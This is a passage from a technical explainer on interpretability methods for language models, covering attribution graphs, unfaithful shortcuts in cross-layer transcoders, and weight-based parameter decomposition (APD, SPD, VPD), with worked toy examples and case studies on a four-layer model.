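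Fixing the attention patterns also removes part of the explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the network attended to that word, which is the interesting step. In other cases, the error nodes hide the mechanism. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes.

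### Checking the graph in the original network

Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing latents in the original network. Their graph for "36+59=" in Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as it would if the network had added 9 to itself in the last digit. But suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The graph therefore captured the separation between the paths but did not predict the exact result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to a wider range of Haiku's behaviour.

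These checks are weaker than they might seem. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed during the intervention, so a direct effect of one latent on the next is almost guaranteed to appear. The intervention mainly tests whether the effect continues to later latents and the output as the graph predicts. They usually test whole supernodes and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push latents well below zero to change the answer.

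In a more systematic test over 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the important connections. They also made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original network. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the activations better.

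### A transcoder that skips a step

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an attribution graph primarily explains the replacement model. The earlier worry that a transcoder can match a layer's output by different steps therefore applies to the whole graph. Olah notes that requiring a transcoder to reproduce the network's state after every layer helps guard against this, since two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this safeguard because an early latent can supply a later layer's output without using anything computed in between.

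*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in the small logical network described earlier, which has hand-set weights. The network computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)" from four inputs, each +1 or −1, where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

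One neuron in the second layer then combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If $d$ changes to 1, $g$ and $i$ both fall to 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. It learned eight first-layer latents that work as a lookup table. Four of them each recognise one of the four inputs for which the formula is true, and they write the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A researcher reading this circuit would conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the intermediate results, but cutting the connection between the layers in the real network destroys the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

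The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. The penalty on each latent depends on the combined length of its output vectors, which grows slowly as the latent writes to more layers. A latent that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs only $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate latents would incur four times the penalty. The first layer needs active latents anyway, so giving them extra outputs adds less to the penalty than activating new latents in later layers.

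One commenter objected that the replacement gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, and that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

There is some evidence of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of why the model predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence, after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the graph from separate transcoders also contained general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11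 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The general latents therefore seem to play a real part in the prediction, but the model's true mechanism is unknown, and the separate transcoders could be adding steps that the model does not take.

Cross-layer graphs are easy to read because they merge repeated latents, but this merging also creates the shortcuts. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents with separate transcoders, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in a single layer. Merging the seven steps helps if they only repeat the same information. But the separate transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

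### Proposed remedies

Olah's proposal addresses faithfulness most directly, by penalizing a transcoder for responding to small input changes differently from the layer it imitates. Comparing every response would take an enormous amount of computation, so he estimates the mismatch by testing random directions, which takes much less. A transcoder might still satisfy the penalty without copying the mechanism, by using latents that have large weights but are barely active.

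For cross-layer transcoders, the simplest proposal is to penalize each layer's output separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts, but the transcoder could still skip steps within that range.

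Another option is to make the connections between latents sparse. In a preliminary experiment on Pythia-70M, a researcher trained cross-layer transcoders in which each latent could depend on only a limited set of earlier latents, chosen during training. The resulting circuit needs no pruning, because two latents are either connected or not. But a sparsely connected network trained only to copy the original could do so by a different method, so the training also included ordinary transcoder passes that read the original activations. Reconstruction improved with more connections per latent but remained poor even at about 100, and many latents stopped firing. The experiment shows that such transcoders can be trained, but it does not yet show that their circuits are more faithful.

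Making a circuit smaller can make it less faithful. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that when a network has few non-zero weights from the start, pruning it can produce circuits that the original network didn't use. A small circuit that performs the task well therefore still needs intervention tests.

### Splitting a neuron by its circuits

The methods above start with a dictionary of latents and then look for connections. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) instead uses connections to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron, on the assumption that each meaning reaches the neuron through a different circuit in the layers below.

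For a neuron $k$ in an image classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to its activation $A_k$:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

This is the attribution-patching estimate for setting neuron $i$ to zero, with the sign reversed. They then grouped the 100 lists of contributions into clusters and treated each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. One neuron that responded to both hairy dogs and mazes split into a dog neuron and a maze neuron. They calculated a new image's contributions and assigned the image to the nearest cluster.

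Dreyer and colleagues used a separate image model, CLIP, to measure how similar the images in each cluster were. Clustering by contributions gave more coherent groups than clustering by the activations in the neuron's own layer. Activations reflect everything in an image, including a boat that the neuron ignores, while contributions reflect only what the neuron uses. PURE needs no SAE, but researchers have to choose the number of clusters, and choosing two will split even a neuron with only one meaning. The scores measure only the images' similarity according to CLIP, so they don't show whether the classifier uses the two meanings differently in later layers.

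## Splitting the weights into components

Transcoders only imitate a network's layers, so they can skip steps that the layers perform. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the network's own weights. If the pieces of a weight matrix add up to the matrix, running all of them together is the same as running the original layer. Researchers then have to test which pieces the network needs on a given input and whether each piece does one understandable thing.

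This approach also covers attention, which the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues treated as fixed. Attention patterns depend on weight matrices, and Goodfire, the company behind the newest of these methods, splits those matrices the same way as any others.

### Rank-one pieces

The basic piece is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector $U_c$ and a row vector $V_c^\top$. Researchers call it a parameter subcomponent and write a weight matrix approximately as a sum of many of them:

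$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the layer's input with $V_c$, multiplies $U_c$ by that number, and adds the result to the output. If $V_c = (1, 0)$ and $U_c = (0, 2)$, the input $(3, 5)$ produces $(0, 6)$, and every other input also produces a multiple of $(0, 2)$.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which is the smallest number of subcomponents that could rebuild it. The essay *making sense of parameter space decomposition* illustrates this with the toy network that represents five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Its output matrix has rank two, so two subcomponents could rebuild it, but most inputs would need both. With five subcomponents, one per feature, an input that contains a single feature needs only one. The other four add some interference, which the final ReLU removes.

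Some operations need several subcomponents at once. In another example from the essay, a network stores the time of day as an angle in a plane and adds three hours by rotating it 45 degrees. Two subcomponents can perform this rotation exactly for every time of day, whereas a transcoder would need separate latents for many times.

### From APD to VPD

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, so a method needs a criterion for choosing among them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the top $k$, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known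 mechanisms of three toy models with only small errors.

APD was impractical for larger networks. Each component needed as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings, including $k$, which researchers had to choose in advance. Gradient estimates of importance are also often poor. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (April 2025) describes a variant that also looks for subnetworks in the space of weights, each involved in the predictions for only part of the training data.

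Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed APD's problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). SPD uses rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory. It learns to predict which subcomponents the network can do without, rather than estimating their importance from gradients as APD does. It tests these predictions by scaling those subcomponents down by random amounts. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD could not handle.

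In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a whole language model. They call their new method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) because it also tests the component removals that do the most damage.

### How VPD works

VPD gives every weight matrix a fixed number of subcomponents. Whatever they fail to cover goes into a remainder:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

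The subcomponents and the remainder therefore always add up to $W$. VPD assumes that the network should always work without the remainder, which training makes small.

A separate network, the causal importance function, predicts a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that removing all or part of it should not change the output. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues used an eight-layer transformer as the causal importance function. It reads the language model's activations at every layer and position, including positions after the token being scored. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

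With a predictor this large, there is a risk that it does part of the computation itself, by switching on whichever subcomponents happen to give the right output. VPD reduces this risk by using each prediction only as a lower limit. The factor that multiplies a subcomponent, called its mask, is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1. If the importance is 0.3, the mask can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and if it is 0, anything from 0 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The masked weight matrix is

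$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta$$

VPD compares the original network's predictions, $P$, with the predictions from the masked weights, $P_r$. It draws the values of $r$ at random in some comparisons, and in others adjusts them by gradient ascent to make $P_r$ as bad as possible.

Two of the other losses depend on how often the network needs each subcomponent. For a batch of $n$ tokens, VPD computes

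$$s_c = \sum_{t=1}^{n} g_{t,c}^{\,p}$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to this sum at the start but about 0.4 at the end, so the penalty on small importances grows. The full loss is a weighted sum of five terms, where $N$ is the number of weights that VPD decomposes.

| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | $\mathbb{E}_r\,D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P_r)$ | 0.5 |
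| Adversarial masks | $\max_r D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P_r)$ | 0.5 |
| Importance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c$ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$ | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}^2$ | 10,000,000 |

Without the importance loss, the causal importance function could assign 1 to everything. The frequency loss encourages VPD to separate unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that seemed to do two things, depending on the sign of the dot product with $V_c$. Suppose the network needs such a subcomponent on 1,000 tokens in a batch, 500 for each job. Splitting it in two doesn't change the importance loss, because the $s_c$ still total 1,000, but it reduces the sum in the frequency loss from 9,967 to 8,969.

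VPD trains with adversarial masks because random masks rarely include the worst combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without adversarial masks, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the output worse than random. A full search at every training step would be too slow, so VPD updates the adversarial values three times per step and carries them over to the next batch.

### Why parts must be removable in any combination

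A weaker test would remove all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents together and check the output once. This can miss subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are the only possible next words after some prompt, and a network gives them equal probability. Subcomponent A adds 3 to the score of "tea" and subcomponent B subtracts 3 from it. On other prompts only one of them has an effect, so neither is redundant.

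| Mask of A | Mask of B | Change in the score of "tea" | Probability of "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | +3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 18% |

Removing both A and B is harmless, so an importance of 0 for each would pass the weaker test. Under VPD's rule, importances of 0 allow every row of the table. Random masks would shift the score by 1 on average, and adversarial masks by 3. Giving only A an importance of 1 doesn't help, because B's mask could still be 0. Both therefore need an importance of 1, so the explanation has to include two active mechanisms that cancel out.

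The rule works less well for backups, as in the earlier "Paris" example. VPD can give one of two interchangeable subcomponents an importance of 1 and the other 0, and no permitted mask will change the answer. The importance loss favours this over giving both an importance of 1, so the explanation can omit a mechanism that the network uses. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) raise this problem in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* and consider it far from settled.

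#### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to show what the weaker test would allow. For every text $x$ in the training data, they invent a set of weights $\theta_x$ that produces the network's original output on $x$. Each $\theta_x$ has an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other text. One more component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the components sum to the original weights.

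The components of this decomposition add up to the network's weights. It uses one component per text, and that component gives the right output on its own. But anyone could build this decomposition without looking inside the network, so it is only a lookup table of inputs and outputs.

VPD's rule excludes it because $\theta_x$ must also work when any other components are present, fully or in part. The invented components need not be compatible, so adding $\theta_y$ while the network processes $x$ will generally ruin the output.

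The same cheat can happen on a small scale. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes a layer that returns a two-dimensional input unchanged. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, one for each dimension, and most inputs need both. A fake decomposition could use four subcomponents that each copy the part of the input along one direction, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. An input at 45 degrees needs only the 45-degree subcomponent, so the fake decomposition looks sparser than the correct one.

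The four fake subcomponents add up to twice the correct matrix, so the remainder subtracts the correct matrix once. Keeping the remainder but removing the three "unneeded" subcomponents reduces the output to zero. Keeping all four subcomponents and removing the remainder gives twice the correct output. Setting the masks of the three subcomponents and the remainder to 0.5 gives exactly the correct output, so VPD has to vary the masks independently.

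The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If $S_1$ is the set of subcomponents that the network needs on text $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set it needs on $x_2$, then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

where $f(x \mid S)$ is the output on $x$ with only the subcomponents in $S$. In principle, researchers could use this to build up explanations of single texts into an account of the whole network. An attribution graph of a single prompt offers no such guarantee.

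### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the embedding. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and feedforward layers and allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 subcomponents, about 2% of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

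The table shows the model's loss with different masks, leaving out the remainder in every case. The last column gives pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
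| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% shows that the subcomponents together nearly equal the original weights, but it does not test sparse explanations, because it uses all the subcomponents at every token. The row for importance above 0 uses only the 205 needed subcomponents. With only those, the model gives the correct token about 21% less probability on a typical prediction and recovers 12% of the compute. An explanation that mentions only the needed subcomponents therefore leaves out much of what the model has learned.

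Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the figures in that row by adding the measure to the training loss, but they chose not to because a decomposition can score well on it without capturing how the network works, as the lookup table does. They also compare their 8–27% with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported after inserting an SAE at one layer of GPT-4. VPD's figures are more impressive in that it replaces every layer rather than one. But the two models are very different sizes, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both were trained about equally efficiently.

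### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four feedforward layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether they counted sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters.

This comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while ordinary transcoders train to match each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer had a general advantage. The result depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders.

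| Method | Rise in loss with original activations | Rise in loss with accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained with accumulated errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but did far worse under the others. A transcoder that closely copied its layer would do well under both. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with accumulated errors learn to compensate for earlier errors as well as to imitate the layer.

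VPD's stability is evidence that it does less of this. However, VPD's training already masks random subsets of the matrices, which covers situations similar to both tests. Each transcoder was trained under only one condition, so transcoders trained on a mixture of conditions would be a fairer comparison.

#### Interpretability

Bushnaq and colleagues compared interpretability using intruder detection, with a language model as the judge. When they counted a subcomponent as active only if its importance was above 0.1, VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. VPD scored much lower when they counted any importance above zero. The stricter cutoff is reasonable, because dropping importances below 0.1 raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

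#### Dictionary size and random seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries lead to splitting in VPD, as they do in SAEs, by training it with half, one, two and four times the standard number of subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents, here meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This definition is why the count differs from 9,972. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their latents at both sizes tested, about 4,000 and 32,000.

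They also looked for splitting directly, by comparing output directions between small and large dictionaries. In the small single-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in the large one. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

The second figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because VPD subcomponents often have no close match in another run. Across runs that differed only in their random seed, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its closest match was 0.48, below the threshold for a single match. The stable number of live subcomponents is better evidence, but it doesn't mean that each run finds the same ones.

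| Method | Average similarity to the closest match with another seed |
|---|---|
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions before training | 0.13 |
| Single-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Single-layer transcoder, ordinary training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, ordinary training | 0.61 |

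Ordinary transcoders are clearly more reproducible than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. If so, the name of a particular subcomponent matters less than whether separate runs lead to the same predictions about behaviour, which comparing directions doesn't test.

### How robust the decomposition is

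Under VPD's rule, no permitted mask should change the output much. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running the adversarial optimiser for longer than in training and measuring the KL divergence from the original model.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so a uniform guess would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the divergence is much higher than that, even though the optimiser has changed only the remainder and the subcomponents that VPD marks as at least partly removable. The decomposition therefore falls far short of the strict version of its own requirement.

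Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, though. Suppose that, on some input, a network has 1,000 inactive circuits, of which 500 each add 0.01 to a score and 500 each subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, and removing a random selection would change the score only slightly. But an optimiser that removed all 500 negative ones would raise the score by 5. Most researchers would still call those circuits inactive on that input. To limit such selective removal, Bushnaq and colleagues made the optimiser in this test use the same values for every text in a batch.

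They don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals someone might actually want to make, on the inputs that person cares about. Combining explanations requires keeping the subcomponents needed on two or more texts and removing the rest. The table doesn't measure how well the model works after that removal. Bushnaq and colleagues propose directing the adversarial search towards combinations that matter on other texts, which would test the claim more directly.

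### Larger networks

VPD takes a lot of compute even on a 67-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. The published model sizes and token counts imply that training the causal importance function took roughly twice as much compute as training the language model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the compute needed by decomposing only what the network uses on chosen inputs. On those inputs, the optimiser can remove the remainder of the weights, so the subcomponents have to perform the computation without it. On all other text, the remainder stays in place. For code in CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. They also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Narrow targets may worsen the problem with backups, because the remainder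 can absorb any mechanism that the subcomponents don't need.

VPD's results on larger models are much less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained VPD on one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. ASPD trains an SAE-like encoder on the network's activations and pairs each latent with a rank-one piece of the matrix, and that piece is switched on whenever the latent is active.

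For the editing test, they chose features from a separate SAE, removed the subcomponents that seemed to affect those features most, and measured how well the change was confined to them. The table gives the result relative to removing random subcomponents, so 1 means no better than random. Random guessing would score 0.20 on intruder detection.

| Model | Intruder score, VPD | Intruder score, ASPD | Editing, VPD | Editing, ASPD |
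|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents scored barely above chance on interpretability, and a stricter cutoff for importance didn't change this. Cao and colleagues suspected that the final predictions provide too weak a training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. But training VPD to also match the matrix's own output raised the intruder scores only slightly, to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24.

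The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and VPD is hard to tune. Cao and colleagues gave the sparsity loss the same weight for all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say that this weight usually needs adjusting for each model. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the sparsity loss automatically and reached the same conclusions. For the GPT-2 matrix, they allowed 24,576 subcomponents, eight times as many as Bushnaq and colleagues used for a matrix of the same shape. The results show that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but not how well it would work there after careful tuning.

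ASPD also drops the two requirements that distinguish VPD from a transcoder, which are that the pieces add up to the original matrix and that the output survives removals in any combination. Cao and colleagues show that an ordinary transcoder is a special case of their approach. ASPD's better scores are therefore evidence that its pieces are easier to label and edit, but the pieces could still reproduce a matrix's output differently from the original network.

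## What separated weight components reveal about behaviour

Splitting the weights into subcomponents doesn't explain what the network does with them. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues studied the four-layer language model that they had decomposed with VPD. They looked at the text that activates a subcomponent, measured how it interacts with others, and ablated it in the original model. To explain a single prediction, they also pruned every subcomponent that the prediction didn't need.

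A subcomponent can be active in two senses. Its activation is the size of its output, with a sign:

$$a_c = \lVert U_c \rVert\, V_c^\top x$$

A subcomponent's causal importance is VPD's prediction of whether the network needs that subcomponent on a given token. This often doesn't match the subcomponent's activation. For example, one subcomponent in the second layer has a high activation on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but its importance is usually high only after "it", "there" or "here", so the network seems to need it in "there is" but not in "she is".

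### Attention to recent tokens

The disagreement makes sense once the subcomponent's partners are known. It belongs to the query matrix of an attention layer, so it can affect the output only by matching a key from an earlier token. Each attention layer in this model has six heads, which compute separate attention patterns. VPD splits the query and key matrices into rank-one pieces, so apart from a small remainder, the attention score in head $h$ between a token at position $t$ and an earlier one at position $t'$ is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

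$$\text{score}_h(t,t') = \sum_{c,\,c'} \left(V_{Q,c}^\top x_t\right)\left(U_{Q,c}^{h\,\top}\, R_{t-t'}\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\right)\left(V_{K,c'}^\top x_{t'}\right)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the query subcomponent $c$ and the key subcomponent $c'$ respond to their tokens. The middle factor measures how well their outputs match. This match depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens, because the model encodes distance by rotating queries and keys relative to each other (the matrix $R$). Suppose the two outputs line up perfectly when the tokens are one position apart, and each further position turns one of them by 30 degrees. The match is then 1 at a distance of one, 0.87 at two, 0.5 at three, 0 at four and negative at five. This example uses a single rotation, but real heads combine many rotations at different speeds.

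Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the middle factor for every pair of query and key subcomponents in the second layer, after adjusting for the lengths and usual signs of the outer factors. In the pair that stood out, the query subcomponent has a non-zero importance on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. The two match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. This pattern, which attention to recent tokens requires, appears in several heads.

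Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference, but this comparison is a little unfair because attention was averaged over many prompts, and a subcomponent that the network rarely uses would barely change the average. Still, the drop across heads is good evidence that they share the behaviour, even though it would usually be attributed to one head in this layer that puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

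It is less clear that the pair is a single mechanism. A commenter on the LessWrong post *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters* thought that VPD would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them on every token. Several head-specific circuits that are always in use could therefore end up in one subcomponent.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and is important on 16% of tokens. These two match best at longer distances, so they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The linking-verb subcomponent has two main partners, which respond to "it" and mostly to "there", respectively. This explains why the linking-verb subcomponent matters in "there is" but not in "she is". However, the detector is crude and often directs attention from a verb to an unrelated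 "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Pruning to one prediction

Even on a simple prompt, the model uses hundreds of subcomponents. To find the ones responsible for one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and adjust only their importances on that prompt. They favour importances that give the chosen word a high probability, and penalise every importance above zero. Subcomponents whose importance reaches zero are left out.

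They did this with two kinds of masking. Simple masking multiplies each subcomponent by its importance, which removes all the unneeded ones at once. Adversarial masking applies VPD's stricter rule, so the prediction must also hold under random and deliberately harmful partial removals.

They then connect the remaining subcomponents in an attribution graph, like the graphs that other researchers build from transcoders. The edge from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ is

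$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

where $g_{c'}$ is the importance of $c'$. The asterisk means that the slope leaves out any effect that passes through other subcomponents, so the edge measures only direct influence.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Adversarial pruning left 150 subcomponents, and the two strongest direct contributions to "her" came from different pathways.

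1. The first pathway carries information about gender. Subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer moves the result to the position of "lost", where the model makes its prediction. One of these first-layer subcomponents is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, some of them scientific, so it appears to be polysemantic.
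2. The second pathway starts from "lost". Subcomponents in the first and third layers respond to verbs and raise the probability of a pronoun.

Ablating the last subcomponent of the gender pathway changed the original model's top prediction from "her" to "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and that the pathway overrides it.

The matching prompt about a prince gives some further support. Adversarial pruning left 160 subcomponents, of which 95 also appeared at the same position in the princess graph. They included the verb pathway but not the female one. Simple masking left only six subcomponents. Those that carried information from "prince" were active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his".

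That last result is weaker than it looks, because the pruning had selected the six for producing "his" in an almost identical sentence. The ablation is better evidence because it left the rest of the model in place. Both results come from one sentence pattern, and a default could differ for other nouns and verbs.

### Closing an angle bracket

In the prompt `< u , v >`, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v". Adversarial pruning left 158 subcomponents, and most seem to specialise in brackets and other delimiters. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated several of them in the original model.

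| Ablated subcomponents | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| One in the last feedforward layer | 0.158 |
| One in the third feedforward layer | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| Five attention outputs in the second layer | 0.015 |
| Fourteen attention outputs in the third layer | 0.02 |
| Two attention outputs in the last layer | 0.498 |

Removing the two feedforward subcomponents moved probability to other delimiters, such as ")", so the model still predicted a closing delimiter, but no longer an angle bracket. Removing the attention outputs in the third layer had a similar effect, raising the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279.

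The second layer is harder to interpret. Without its five attention outputs, the model's top prediction was the end of the document, with a probability of only 0.056, which looks more like general disruption than the loss of one fact about brackets. Removing a third attention output in the last layer almost eliminates the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this output mainly sets the typical size of activations. So a large drop after an ablation can come from a subcomponent with no specific role in the behaviour.

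The graph suggests the two attention layers partly work in sequence. The second layer brings information about "<" to the position of "v", where it helps trigger a third-layer query for an opening delimiter. None of the queries seemed to depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether the model would also predict ">" straight after "u". It did, with probability 0.119. The explanation thus led to a correct prediction about a case the graph did not cover, which is a small but real success. The model did not predict ">" after the comma itself, presumably because a comma means more is coming.

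### Why the small graphs mislead

Simple masking reduced the bracket graph from 158 subcomponents to 14, making it much easier to read. Information about "<" passes through attention in the third layer to the feedforward subcomponents that favour ">", including the two whose removal lowered the probability to 0.046. With only these 14, the model still predicts ">", but the prediction fails completely under adversarial masking.

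The princess prompt has the most complete figures. The last three columns give the probability of "her" when the pruned subcomponents are absent, randomly masked or adversarially masked.

| Pruning method | Subcomponents | Absent | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple masking | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial masking | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

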